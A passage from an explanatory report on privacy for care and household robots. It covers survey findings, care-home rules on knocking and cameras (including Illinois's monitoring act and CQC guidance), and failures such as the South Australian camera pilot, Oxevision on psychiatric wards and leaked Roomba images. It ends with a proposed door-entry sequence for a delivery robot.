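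This seems to contradict the interview study *Is it always watching?*, in which few participants thought mobility would make other privacy risks worse. The results may differ because the 90 participants in the rating study each rated all twelve assistants, so they could hardly avoid noticing that some moved more than others. Someone who lives with one robot doesn't have other assistants to compare it with.

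People also care about who is controlling the robot. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2019), in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, ran four online experiments in which people watched an animated robot in a home. The robot's movements were the same for everybody, but a paragraph of text introduced its remote operator either as a friend or relative, or as a near-stranger. In the first experiment, 64 people saw the robot open a refrigerator, look inside and close it. Those who thought their sister was operating it were much more comfortable than those who thought it was a home appraiser (a difference of 0.85 standard deviations). Many called the appraiser "nosy". Each person saw only one version, so the result can't come from people comparing the two operators.

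In the fourth experiment, 65 people watched a guest tour their home by robot before a party. All four measures of privacy concern were much higher when the guest was a stranger. Asked which scene was worst, 45 people chose the robot looking into a desk drawer, 14 chose it seeing a messy bedroom with underwear in view, and only two chose it making eye contact with them. People who trusted the operator more were less concerned, but trust explained at most a quarter of the variation in concern. Companies that plan to have remote workers steer their robots may face the higher level of concern, since those workers will be strangers to almost every customer.

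In the second half of that experiment, people were less concerned about the robot interfering with their belongings, whichever operator came second. Rueben and colleagues believe that people got used to the robot, though they also suggest that the scenario may have started to feel less real. If people do get used to a robot, a household that raises no objections after a month may not have agreed to what the robot does.

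### How a robot can show that it isn't watching

Windl and colleagues then asked three focus groups, with 22 people in total, how a robot should signal that its camera, microphone or internet connection is off. The groups came up with 86 signals, of which 33 physically block the sensor, like a cover over the lens, and 53 only indicate its state, like a light or a spoken message. Participants noted that users can rely on a cover without trusting the manufacturer, but not on a light.

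In a survey of 1,720 people, each of whom rated one signal, the three signals that made people feel best protected were a cover over the camera, a detached microphone and an unplugged microphone cable. Eight of the ten signals rated best overall physically blocked something. But people rated a robot poorly when it covered its ears with its hands or parked against a pillow, perhaps because they know that microphones can pick up sound through hands and pillows.

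The best-rated signals are hard to use during an errand. The robot carrying water needs its camera to find its way across the bedroom, so it can't cover the lens until it stops. It could disconnect its microphone at the door, since it doesn't need to hear anything to deliver the glass. The roommate behind the curtain would see neither signal. The focus groups recommended sound for a robot that is out of sight, but here a sound meant to reassure her would interrupt the wash.

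### How far people disagree

Averages hide a lot of disagreement. Abdi and colleagues looked for general rules that held in at least roughly two-thirds of cases in their data. The rule that a partner may receive information held in 71% of cases, and the rule that a housekeeper may not receive it held in 72%. A robot that followed either rule would therefore go against more than a quarter of the judgements. Rules against sharing with neighbours (88%) or advertisers (86%) held more often.

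More detail about the person or the situation did not improve predictions much. For flows of information to other people, a statistical model that used only the recipient classified 66% of the judgements correctly. Adding the type of information raised this to 72%, and adding age, education, privacy attitudes, the purpose and several other factors raised it to only 73%. Much of the remaining disagreement must come from things the researchers did not measure, such as whether someone gets on with their sister.

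People disagreed even more about the robots' signals. The middle half of the ratings for a typical signal covered about 50 points of the 100-point scale, although these figures are rough because only 20 people rated each signal. In the chess experiment by Rueben and colleagues, general dislike of telepresence robots explained about half of the variation in people's reactions.

Members of the same family disagree too. In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) gave six parent-and-child pairs a booklet of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a robot may tell a girl's parents that she ate an extra cookie. Parents tended to accept the child's answer on matters they considered the child's business, like homework and tidying up toys. Pairs who could not agree wrote in a third answer instead of choosing yes or no. Six families are too few to establish a norm, but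 their answers suggest that a setting with only "allow" and "block" leaves out an answer people want.

### Where owners and bystanders part

Participants playing owners and bystanders gave similar ratings when Frik and colleagues asked which information flows were acceptable. Role had no significant effect on its own, and neither did the situation or how much the owner had disclosed. But each participant was given only one role, one situation and one level of disclosure, so none of them compared the alternatives directly.

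The two groups disagreed about who should control the data and how long it should be kept. Of those playing owners, 44% thought it acceptable for owners to share a bystander's data, compared with 25% of those playing bystanders. Keeping the data for a month was acceptable to 64% of owners and 53% of bystanders. Owners were twice as likely to say that bystanders need no privacy controls (12% against 6%). Owners also found it acceptable for an owner to use the data to monitor work, but bystanders did not. These gaps are moderate, but they matter because the owner configures the device.

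Bystanders sometimes accepted more than owners did. People imagining themselves as overnight guests accepted the use of door-lock data to enforce house rules, while people imagining themselves as hosts did not. Frik and colleagues suggest that guests may feel obliged to accept what their host has installed. If so, a bystander's agreement is weaker evidence of willingness than an owner's.

When asked what controls bystanders should have, 21% of participants mentioned being told about the device and 17% mentioned a way to opt out, such as muting or covering it. Only 6% mentioned asking for the bystander's permission. The question was open-ended, so participants who didn't mention permission did not necessarily reject it.

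The *AgeTech Sector Report* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, found a similar gap, with caregivers consistently more positive about technology for older adults than the older adults themselves. The gap was widest for features such as cameras, which caregivers saw as relief from their workload and older adults saw as surveillance. A care home that asks only relatives and staff will therefore probably overestimate how welcome its robot is to residents.

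### Who answered, and what people do in practice

The people in these surveys are mostly young and healthy. Only 35 of the 1,738 participants in the survey by Abdi and colleagues were 65 or over. The participants who rated the twelve assistants were 19 to 62 years old, and those in the party experiment were 32 on average. Acceptance fell with age in the voice-assistant survey, but 35 people are too few to show whether the trend continues among people in their eighties. Most samples were American, and all participants could read and complete an online form, which excludes many people with dementia. Frik and colleagues name assisted living as a setting for future research.

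*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* reports an American survey of 825 people, of whom 496 were over 64. Of the 825, 201 were worried about their own memory, though that is very different from living with memory loss. Most people of all ages rated each of five ways to control monitoring technology as very or extremely important, and their comfort with the technology depended on having such controls.

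People's behavior can also differ from what they say. Caine and colleagues cite earlier research in which what online shoppers disclosed did not match their stated preferences. In their own experiment, 18 older adults prepared a surprise party in view of a camera or a robot. Some went to great lengths to hide the party, censoring their phone calls, walking backwards or moving everything into another room. Others said that hiding had never occurred to them or that they were too busy following instructions. A survey question about privacy makes people think about the subject in a way that a passing robot does not.

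The same participants expected to feel less comfortable showering in a monitored home, but slightly more comfortable exercising or dancing. The researchers suggest that people might welcome a monitor when they could fall. The increases were small and varied widely between people, so they may be due to chance. Still, ARIIA's *Privacy and safety*, an Australian review of aged care research, describes a similar trade-off. Some older people accepted surveillance when it helped them keep living independently, and considered a monitored home more private than a care home. People who already live in a care home can't get that benefit, so they may be less willing to accept a camera.

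## What do care homes require of people who enter a room or install a camera?

Surveys have included few care home residents, but regulators have written rules for how others should behave in residents' rooms. The rules on entering and looking mostly concern staff, while the most detailed rules on recording concern cameras that residents or their families install. Neither set fully fits a robot that belongs to the care home, so its builder has to work out which parts of each should apply to it.

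### Knocking, curtains and photographs

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees standards in American nursing homes that take public funding. Its manual for inspectors, *State Operations Manual Appendix PP* (2025), covers dignity under the tag F550. The examples it gives there of protecting residents' private space include "knocking on doors and requesting permission before entering" and closing doors when a resident asks. Someone who knocks while pushing the door open hasn't received permission. A self-inspection guide from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) is clearer on this point, since it has homes check whether staff wait to be asked in.

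Under F550, staff should also not discuss residents where others can overhear private information. In the standing case, this rule would stop a care worker from telling the son about the roommate's wash, and a robot should have no more freedom. Inspectors also look at whether staff try to understand the preferences of residents who can't put them into words, and whether they give people with cognitive impairments time to respond. Knocking, waiting two seconds and going in would not give many nursing home residents enough time to respond.

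CMS covers visual privacy during washing, dressing and treatment under another tag, F583. A training summary, AAPACN's *F583 Personal Privacy/Confidentiality of Records*, lists privacy curtains and closed doors during care. CMS's *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2017) defines "full visual privacy" as being able to withdraw completely from public view without help from staff, and newer homes must hang a curtain from the ceiling around each bed in a shared room. These curtains suit human visitors, who are of roughly predictable height and know to look away from a gap, but a camera at knee height may see under the hem.

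Consumer Voice's *Unauthorized Photographs and Recordings* (2024) quotes a memo from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) on recording in care homes. Under the memo, staff violate a resident's privacy if they photograph or record the resident, or the resident's private space, without written consent from the resident or a representative. Examples include photographing the furnishings in an empty room or someone eating in the dining room. CMS was responding to staff who had posted compromising pictures of residents on social media, so the memo addresses abuse by employees, not navigation software. Still, a care home would struggle to justify letting its robot keep hundreds of photographs of an empty bedroom to improve its map when a care worker may not keep one without written consent.

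In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects care services against regulations. Bedspace's *The Use of Surveillance Technology* (2024), a handbook for care staff, lists Regulation 10 (dignity and respect) and Regulation 11 (need for consent) among those that apply to cameras and microphones. According to CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service*, surveillance that a provider uses to keep people safe or monitor their wellbeing is part of their care and must meet the same regulations as the rest of it. The provider has to tell everyone affected, in conversation or with clear notices, and in some circumstances needs their consent. Hidden devices are likely to be appropriate only rarely and for a short time.

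Recordings also count as personal information, which a separate regulator oversees. Partly because many care services are people's homes, CQC expects homes with CCTV to have completed a data protection impact assessment, a written account of the risks and the reasons for accepting them. Where a resident can't consent, HCPA's *Updated guidance on CCTV surveillance cameras in care settings* calls for a capacity assessment and a best-interests decision for each person, so a single decision for a whole dementia wing would not be enough.

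### How often staff follow the rules

Good figures on how often care workers knock are hard to find. ReadyRule's *F583 Privacy and Confidentiality*, which compiles federal inspection data, shows that inspectors have cited 2,288 nursing homes under the privacy tag. Lapses are therefore common enough to matter, but the count doesn't show how often they happen. Inspectors observe a home for only a few hours, and the count leaves out the times staff entered properly.

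Staff also behave differently when an inspector is present. In AAPC's *Stave Off Privacy And Dignity Tags With These Simple Tactics*, care-home consultant Gene Larrabee says forgetting to knock is one of the most common reasons for citations and blames nerves on inspection day. If he is right, staff forget less often on ordinary days than the citations suggest. But they could just as easily be more careful in front of an inspector and forget more often on ordinary days. Either way, a robot that learned to enter rooms by copying staff would also copy their lapses, so the written rule is a safer place to start.

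### A camera in a resident's room in Illinois

The rules for staff are short because a supervisor can supply the details. Laws on cameras in residents' rooms have to specify much more, and the Illinois act comes close to a complete permission system. Nursing-home residents in Illinois have had a right to install a camera since 2016. In June 2026 the governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494*, which extends the right to assisted living from 1 January 2027. The extension covers about 28,600 more people, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois Expands Electronic Monitoring Rights to Assisted Living and Shared Housing*.

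Monitoring can begin only after the home has received a signed form. Normally the resident signs it, but a court-appointed guardian with full authority over the person (a "plenary guardian") can also sign. Other proxies can sign only if a physician finds that the resident can't understand and appreciate what monitoring involves, and the resident has not objected. The right to decide then passes in a fixed order to a health care agent, a representative under state care-home law, the spouse, a parent, an adult child and finally a brother or sister. An adult child needs the written agreement of the resident's other adult children, and a brother or sister needs that of the other siblings.

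Before signing, the proxy must ask the resident, in front of an employee of the home, whether she wants to be monitored. The proxy must explain the kind of device, the conditions she could set, who might receive the recordings and that she can refuse all recording. The form records her response. She objects if she declines "orally, visually, or through the use of auxiliary aids or services", so a shake of the head is enough. Her objection prevents every proxy on the list from signing, even though a physician has just found that she doesn't understand the question and her consent would not be valid under the act.

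The exception is the plenary guardian, who does not have to ask the resident first and can sign even if the resident objects. This gap is surprising because residents with such guardians already have the least control over their lives.

A roommate must also consent in writing. The same list of proxies can consent for her, and her dissent has the same protection. If she refuses, the home must offer to move one of the two residents to another shared room. If none is free, it must check again every two weeks. When a new roommate moves in, monitoring stops until she consents.

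Residents and roommates can attach any conditions they like. The standard form offers several:

- no audio recording
- no broadcasting of sound or pictures
- camera off or covered during an examination or procedure
- camera off or covered during dressing or bathing
- device off during visits from, for example, a lawyer, a spiritual adviser or an intimate partner

None of these applies unless someone chooses it. A resident who signs without ticking anything has agreed to film her own baths.

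Either woman can withdraw at any time, or have the camera turned off or covered temporarily. But anyone who knowingly obstructs the device without permission from its owner or the owner's proxy commits a misdemeanor, and the clause that protects staff who cover the lens mentions only the owner and the proxy. It is therefore unclear whether a care worker is protected if she covers the camera at the roommate's request, even though the roommate has the right to ask. England has a simpler rule for devices that staff discover. According to CQC's *Surveillance equipment placed by people in your care or their relatives*, deliberately damaging one or deleting its recordings is likely to be a crime, but switching it off is not.

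A sign at the door of the room warns visitors and staff of the camera. Nursing homes also need a sign at each public entrance, but assisted living establishments don't. The home may not look at the recordings without written consent, and no one may share them except to address concerns about residents' health, safety or welfare, or where other laws or legal proceedings require it. The rule limits the purpose of sharing more than who receives the recordings, so a son can send a state inspector a clip of rough handling but can't post a funny clip for his friends.

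Hinshaw's *Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities* adds that the devices may not take still photographs and that a home can be fined up to $10,000 for retaliating against a resident who uses one.

### Other states, and what their laws miss

Levy, Kilgour and Berridge (2019), in *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space*, compared camera rules in the seven states that then had them: Texas, New Mexico, Washington, Oklahoma, Illinois, Utah and Louisiana. By April 2025 there were 18 such states, according to KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities*. The additions were Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota, Ohio, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Virginia and Wyoming. California and Maryland have guidelines instead of laws.

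A Florida bill died in subcommittee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 651* (2025). Hoodline's *Nursing Home Cameras Snubbed Again at Arizona Capitol* (2026) reported that an Arizona bill to create a right to monitor failed in June and only a disclosure law passed. Even a law doesn't guarantee that administrators will accept cameras. Several relatives told KFF Health News that administrators had said cameras weren't allowed but never raised the matter again, and the cameras stayed.

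Levy and colleagues' most serious criticism concerns proxies. Roughly half of American nursing-home residents have dementia, so relatives often make the decision, and most of the seven laws treat a relative's wishes as if they were the resident's. Yet research that Levy and colleagues cite suggests that adult children and spouses are the people most likely to abuse an older person. A camera gives an abusive son footage of his mother, and he controls everything it records. Illinois reduces this risk by requiring a witness to be present when he asks for her consent. Washington goes further by requiring the resident to have identified a threat to her health, safety or property before monitoring starts. She and the home must also agree how long monitoring will last and review the need for it at least every three months. A proxy who wants sound as well as pictures needs a court order.

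Levy and colleagues also doubt that the conditions work in practice. Someone has to turn the camera off before each bath and on again afterwards, and the laws rarely specify who. Nursing assistants are short of time, and a resident with dementia may not notice if they forget. A robot could be more reliable because its software can turn its camera off every time, but it needs to know when a bath has started. If it finds out by looking, it has already done what the condition was meant to prevent. It would have to ask, or rely on the staff's schedule and accept that baths don't always happen on time.

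These laws give care workers little more than a sign on the door, and none of the seven regimes has a process for obtaining their consent. Visitors who dislike the camera can leave, though the resident loses their company, but a care assistant who refuses to enter the room can't do her job. Illinois law does protect workers in one unintended way. Because the home can't watch the recordings without permission from the resident or a proxy, managers can't easily use the camera to time their staff, unless the home owns the camera.

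### What changes when the home owns the robot

The Illinois act defines its video device as a camera in a "fixed position" that a resident places in her own room. A robot that the home sends from room to room meets neither condition. Rhode Island's law is also limited to equipment with a fixed position, according to Hall Render's *Rhode Island Law Update* (2025), and the failed Florida bill, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 651* (2026), specified a camera that could not rotate.

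Much of the consent process depends on the camera staying still. In Texas, a roommate can agree on condition that the camera points away from her. With a fixed camera, she can check this once from her bed and rely on it afterwards. A camera on a robot would meet the condition for only a few seconds before the robot turned around to leave.

Who owns the device matters at least as much. A resident who buys a camera has a reason to want it and can get rid of it, but nobody in a shared bedroom chose the home's robot. A resident might sign a consent form only because she thinks she will otherwise wait longer for her water. Federal rules forbid homes to coerce or punish residents who exercise their rights, so a resident who turns the robot away should still get her water from a person, and about as quickly. Illinois's rule on sharing recordings also stops making sense when the home owns the robot.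 The rule bars the home from accessing recordings without permission, but the home, and perhaps the manufacturer, may have the robot's data from the start.

The federal memo requires written consent for recordings of residents and their rooms, but it doesn't clearly cover a live image that a robot uses to steer and then discards. F550 describes how staff, agency workers and volunteers should treat residents. A robot is none of these, but the regulation behind the guidance makes the home responsible for treating each resident with dignity. The sensible reading is that the home's duty to knock still applies when it sends a robot.

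Arizona's *Senate Bill 1564* (Arizona Legislature, 2026), a new law, is unusual in covering technology that homes run themselves. It required homes to disclose to the state by 1 December 2026 whether they use a system that identifies who enters and leaves a resident's room and tracks what that person does inside. A robot that recognises faces and logs its visits might well count as such a system. But a home can comply with this law by reporting the robot, without any resident's consent.

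The English approach adapts more easily to robots because it depends on what the technology is for. A robot that patrols at night looking for people who have fallen is part of their care, even though it moves. The water robot is a harder case because it uses its camera to steer, so a provider could argue that it doesn't monitor anyone. That argument would be more convincing if the robot kept no images.

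Until legislators address care robots, a home could apply the Illinois procedure to anything its robot records and the rules for staff to how it enters a room. But the limits that Illinois residents may choose, such as no sound and no camera during washing, should apply to the robot by default, and a resident who wants more recording can ask for it. Unlike someone who installs her own camera, the people a robot visits may not have thought about what they want filmed.

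### A sequence for the door

The table turns these rules into steps for the robot with the glass of water. Some steps adapt rules written for people or fixed cameras, so they are proposals rather than existing law.

| Step | Rule it draws on | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up what both residents have agreed to, with any conditions or withdrawals | Illinois act | None, if the records are current |
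| 2. Stop beside the doorway, with the camera turned away from the gap | F583 | Very little |
| 3. Knock and say "I've brought some water", with no other details | F550 | Very little |
| 4. Wait for an answer | F550 | Whether a sound means yes, who made it and how long to wait |
| 5. Ask whether anyone is washing, dressing or having an examination; if so, wait or offer the glass to the care worker | F583; Illinois conditions | How long the water can wait |
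| 6. Go straight to the resident's bed, using coarse images and deleting them at once | F583; federal memo | Whether the camera can see past the curtain |
| 7. Leave if either woman objects | Illinois rule on dissent | Whether a gesture or a noise is an objection |
| 8. Leave the door as the residents want it | F550 | Whose wish counts if they disagree |
| 9. Report any delay to the nurse alone, out of others' hearing | F550 | How much the nurse needs to know |

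Ordinary software can handle the first three steps, but a robot is most likely to go wrong at the fourth. If the care worker calls out "Just a minute!", a speech recogniser will transcribe the words correctly, but a badly designed robot will treat any answer as permission and enter. Silence is harder to interpret. A human carer who hears nothing may look in, because the resident could be asleep or unwell. A robot bringing a glass of water doesn't have that justification, and it can tell a nurse that nobody answered. If it hears a crash and a cry, it has a stronger reason to enter, and it should at least call staff at once.

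The rules also don't settle whose permission counts in a shared room. Illinois lets each roommate veto a camera, but F550 doesn't specify how many people must agree before someone enters. If a roommate could veto every entry, she could stop a robot from bringing her neighbour water. While she is being washed, though, her privacy should come first, because the thirsty resident would only have to wait a few minutes, whereas a robot that went in could see the roommate undressed. As a practical arrangement, the care worker may answer for both residents at the door, but nobody should record that answer as the roommate's consent to anything else.

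The seventh step conflicts with disconnecting the robot's microphone at the door, because the robot then couldn't hear anyone tell it to go away. A compromise would be to listen only for a few words such as "stop" and "out", process the sound on the robot and keep none of it. This still wouldn't help a resident who can't speak. Staff who know her will have learned, for example, that she turns to the wall when she wants to be left alone, and the home could enter that in the robot's records along with her proxy's signature. The robot should leave when she does this, whatever her proxy has signed.

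## What went wrong when homes, care homes and wards were fitted with sensors?

The steps at the door depend on the robot's sensors working, its owner using the data as promised and staff responding when it calls for help. Care homes, hospitals and families have already installed many cameras and other sensors, and in several well-documented cases at least one of these conditions was not met. Most of the devices were fixed in place, but a robot could fail in the same ways.

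### A camera pilot in two South Australian care facilities

In 2015 a resident's daughter hid a camera in an Adelaide nursing home and caught a carer abusing her parent. The case prompted SA Health, the state's health department, to test whether cameras could protect residents. It ran a pilot from March 2021 to March 2022 at two of its own sites, an aged care service at Mount Pleasant and a residential mental health service called Northgate House, and hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the results.

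Cameras and microphones in bedrooms and common areas fed software designed to detect falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". When the software detected one of these, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, which telephoned the staff. Alalouff reports that the centre's operators never viewed footage. But the system saved a clip of each event, from 90 seconds before it to five minutes after. It kept the clip for 60 days, then archived it for seven years.

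The consent terms were better than in many later projects. Devices in a bedroom came on only if the resident, a guardian or another substitute decision-maker agreed, and Australian Seniors News reported that consent could be withdrawn at any stage. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians consented. It is a good sign that the other 16 did not, because it suggests that people felt able to refuse. Slater (2022), in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, made a similar point on behalf of COTA SA, an older people's organisation that had supported the pilot. She also wanted consent to cover common areas. In the pilot it covered only bedrooms, so a resident who had refused a camera still came into view of one in the lounge.

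The software in South Australia's aged care trial generated more than 12,000 alerts that staff could not verify as real events. The health department and the two trial sites had expected up to 10 false alerts a day, but the actual average was about three times that, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*.

Many of these alerts occurred because nurses and care assistants often drop to one knee to help someone, which is good care, and the software mistook the movement for a fall. In October 2021 the project added a "sit fall" alert to deal with crouching, but false alerts then rose sharply. The supplier also made the microphones less sensitive, demonstrated movements for the software to learn from and issued patches to help it tell a person from a coat on a chair.

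The system also missed most real events. It detected less than 2% of them between July and December 2021, and 22% in the last three months of the pilot. Crikey (2022) reported that the system accurately detected real falls, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

Staff paused the alerts 18 times to cope with the volume. By the final months they could no longer answer every alert, and at least once they did not respond to an alert when a resident had fallen. PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. According to the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, the project cost A$839,564, and the equipment stayed in place afterwards but was not operational. Residents would have no easy way to tell from looking at a camera that it was not working.

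The false alerts also affected privacy, because each one triggered a recording. At six and a half minutes a clip, 12,000 false alerts would add up to 1,300 hours of sound and pictures if no clips overlapped. The rule was meant to keep footage of emergencies, but it would also have kept a great deal of footage of ordinary care, much of it showing a care worker kneeling beside someone. InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) reports that, according to the health minister, the review had particularly flagged the privacy of residents who wash and use the toilet in their bedrooms.

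PwC found that residents were generally unconcerned by the false alerts, and that some found the extra visits comforting. Surveys of staff and families found no significant concern about privacy or the security of the footage. But the nurses' union, ANMF (SA Branch), stated in *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022) that staff widely reported discomfort about what the devices did to residents' dignity, more than about being monitored themselves. Both findings could be true, since someone can trust that footage is stored securely and still feel that residents should not be filmed while being washed.

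Staff also had complaints. The "assist" category had originally been called "violence", so an alert could imply that a care worker was abusing someone when she was only helping them up. Some new employees did not know the trial had started. Only a third of staff had felt at least a bit ready for it to begin, and 70% said it had not improved their ability to respond to safety events.

The bedroom cameras had permission to observe. The permission for inference failed because people had agreed to software that would recognise emergencies, and it mostly detected staff giving care. The permission for recording failed as a result. More capable software would probably have avoided much of this, for example by noticing that the person on the floor was wearing a uniform and holding someone's hand. PwC did not assess the technology's underlying capability, and AI models have improved greatly since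 2022, so the pilot's error rates are a poor guide to how a new system would perform.

Consent to a camera can become outdated, however, and better software would not prevent that. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) estimates that about two-thirds of Australian residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment, and warns that some may forget they agreed to a camera. As people's health declines, more of their washing and toileting moves into the bedroom, so a camera that mostly filmed a resident reading when she signed the form may film her being changed two years later.

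### Cameras in English psychiatric bedrooms

In England, the dispute is over cameras that hospitals switched on in patients' bedrooms, in some cases apparently without asking them. The best-known system is Oxevision, from LIO, formerly Oxehealth. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these services, have used it, according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

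Oxevision is a vision-based monitoring system, which uses cameras to track a person's movement or vital signs without contact. An infrared camera in the bedroom measures pulse and breathing rate, and software alerts staff to unusual activity. CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, notes that such systems can also record clips of up to 15 seconds, clear or blurred. Newer systems use radar and show staff a stick figure or a dot.

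The first argument for the cameras on psychiatric wards is that they could help patients sleep. Staff check on patients during the night, and a nurse who can read a patient's breathing rate from the office may not need to open the door and wake them. Staff would then observe patients more but enter their rooms less often, which some patients might prefer.

Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at the supplier, LIO, told a public inquiry that the system had helped staff in 1,774 incidents to respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm. She gave the prevention of falls on a dementia ward as an example. This is the supplier's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those patients staff would have reached in time without the system.

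Independent evidence on vision-based monitoring is limited. The CQC-commissioned review *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) covered 68 documents and 11 interviews. It found limited evidence that the technology reduces self-harm, most of it from one study. In that study, self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% and incidents with ligatures by 48% on wards with the system. One trust reported 26% less use of restraint across four psychiatric intensive care units. Much of the material reviewed came from people or organisations with a particular view of the technology. Some patients' accounts suggested that it could increase self-harm or change its form.

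*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a national systematic review by Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), similarly found too little evidence to conclude that surveillance technologies make psychiatric wards safer. A paper on the website of the campaign group Stop Oxevision argues that a meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. A hospital that films people in bed ought to have better evidence that the cameras improve safety, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that they are useless.

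How trusts tested the system may also have made it look easier to accept. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026), North East London's trust decided to use Oxevision on its wards after a pilot that began in June 2021 in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient from others. Close observation is already normal in seclusion, so although a test there could show whether the equipment measures breathing correctly, it couldn't show whether continuous filming suits an ordinary bedroom.

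Patients describe being given no choice. *A private spy on the ward* (Hunt) reports that a patient called Eliza told staff she did not consent to the filming, and they replied that she could not opt out and that they did not need her consent. Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in August 2022 at an Essex hospital where Oxevision was monitoring her. Her illness included a fear of being spied on. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there was no clear record that Sophie understood the camera or agreed to it, and told the inquiry that the monitoring had contributed to Sophie's paranoia.

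The Lampard Inquiry, which is hearing this evidence, is investigating deaths under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. In October 2025 its counsel asked Cozens whether filming a patient 24 hours a day is a very significant invasion of privacy, and she answered "Possibly, yes". The next day, according to the mental health network NSUN, the Essex trust accepted that staff there and at other trusts might be misusing the system.

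An individual complaint then changed the trust's policy. In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ruled for a patient known as Miss B and told the trust to pay her £925 for the impact on her, as *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* reports. The trust considered suspending the system altogether. It decided instead to leave each camera off unless the patient gives informed consent, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). This is a large change because the camera is no longer on by default for a patient who is too ill or too frightened to object.

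CQC's position, last updated in August 2025, allows the technology but not its blanket use. Patients and staff must know about it, as with other surveillance in care services, but for this technology CQC rules out covert use. Each patient should have an individual care plan or risk assessment covering its use. Services should not introduce it to employ fewer staff, and should not use it as ordinary security CCTV except in exceptional circumstances, such as when an existing clip might corroborate an allegation of abuse.

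Under CQC's guide, services should follow the principles of the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider the patient's views when a patient is legally detained in hospital. For everyone else, they should consider the patient's consent or make a best-interests assessment. Detained patients therefore have weaker protection, even though they can't leave the ward to avoid the camera. NHS England has also published principles on using such technology. The Essex trust's opt-in policy goes further than CQC's guide requires.

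Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. Staff had muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes, according to Nina Ali, a lawyer for families at the inquiry. The inquiry also heard that five patients under Oxevision monitoring at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* points out that this figure doesn't establish that the system caused any of the deaths. Staff may monitor the patients they consider most at risk, so more deaths among them would not be surprising.

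The families' lawyers allege that staff used the cameras in place of visits. Patients and nurses have the same worry, according to research described in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026). The supplier and the regulator say that the technology should not replace care, but a short-staffed ward has a strong incentive to use it that way. At a hearing on 20 October 2026, the lawyers asked the inquiry's chair to recommend suspending the system before she finishes her final report.

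Oxevision failed on consent and the Australian pilot did fairly well, but staff in both places left alerts unanswered. Perfect consent forms would not solve the problem of muted alarms, and a hospital would still lack permission to film someone who had refused, even if its camera never missed an emergency.

### Home recordings that reached strangers

The people watching on the wards were staff, but some home devices have sent pictures to people the household did not know were involved.

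In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had been posted in private groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, which pays people to label pictures so that software can learn from them, and some of these workers had posted them. iRobot replied that it had never sold the test machines, and that the employees and paid volunteers using them had agreed in writing to send it video. It had left it to the testers to keep anything sensitive out of the robot's sight.

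The testers had permitted entry, observation, recording and one act of sharing, but their permission did not cover what happened after that first transfer. Some later told Guo that they felt misled because they had not realised that people would look at the pictures. "We will use your data to improve the product" sounds like a statement about software, and few people would guess that it includes a stranger drawing boxes around objects in pictures of their bathroom.

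In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of doorbells and home cameras, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. It alleged that in 2017 one employee had viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, many from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that Ring's weak security had let hackers take over customers' cameras and harass people through the speakers. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete material derived from videos it should not have reviewed.

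Outsiders have also gained access to robot vacuums, which can move around a home. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken control of Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, driven them around and shouted abuse through them. In early 2026 *The Verge* reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller had found that he could reach thousands of other people's machines. In these cases outsiders could both enter and observe homes, and nobody in the house had given permission for either.

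A robot may have learned never to look into the bathroom, but an intruder who controls its motors and camera can look there anyway. Limits built into the hardware, such as a lens cover that only a person in the room can open, would give better protection. If the robot keeps no images, there is also little for an intruder to steal.

### Remote operators in the home

Companies now sell household robot services that show a stranger the customer's home by design. These services use teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely and sees through its cameras. Tau Robotics introduced a cleaning service of this kind in 2026, and human operators were also due to control 1X's NEO robot at first.

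A remote operator may see the unmade bed and the letters on the table, as a cleaner would, but is usually a stranger, whereas the household meets a cleaner and learns her name. In experiments by Rueben and colleagues, people were more concerned when the operator was a stranger. The household also can't tell whether anyone else is in the room with the operator or whether someone is recording the screen with a phone.

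A robot that normally works by itself is likely to call an operator when its software can't interpret a scene. That will often be when something unusual is happening, such as a person on the floor or two people in a bed that is normally empty at that hour. The operator, a stranger, would therefore see mostly the odd and embarrassing scenes.

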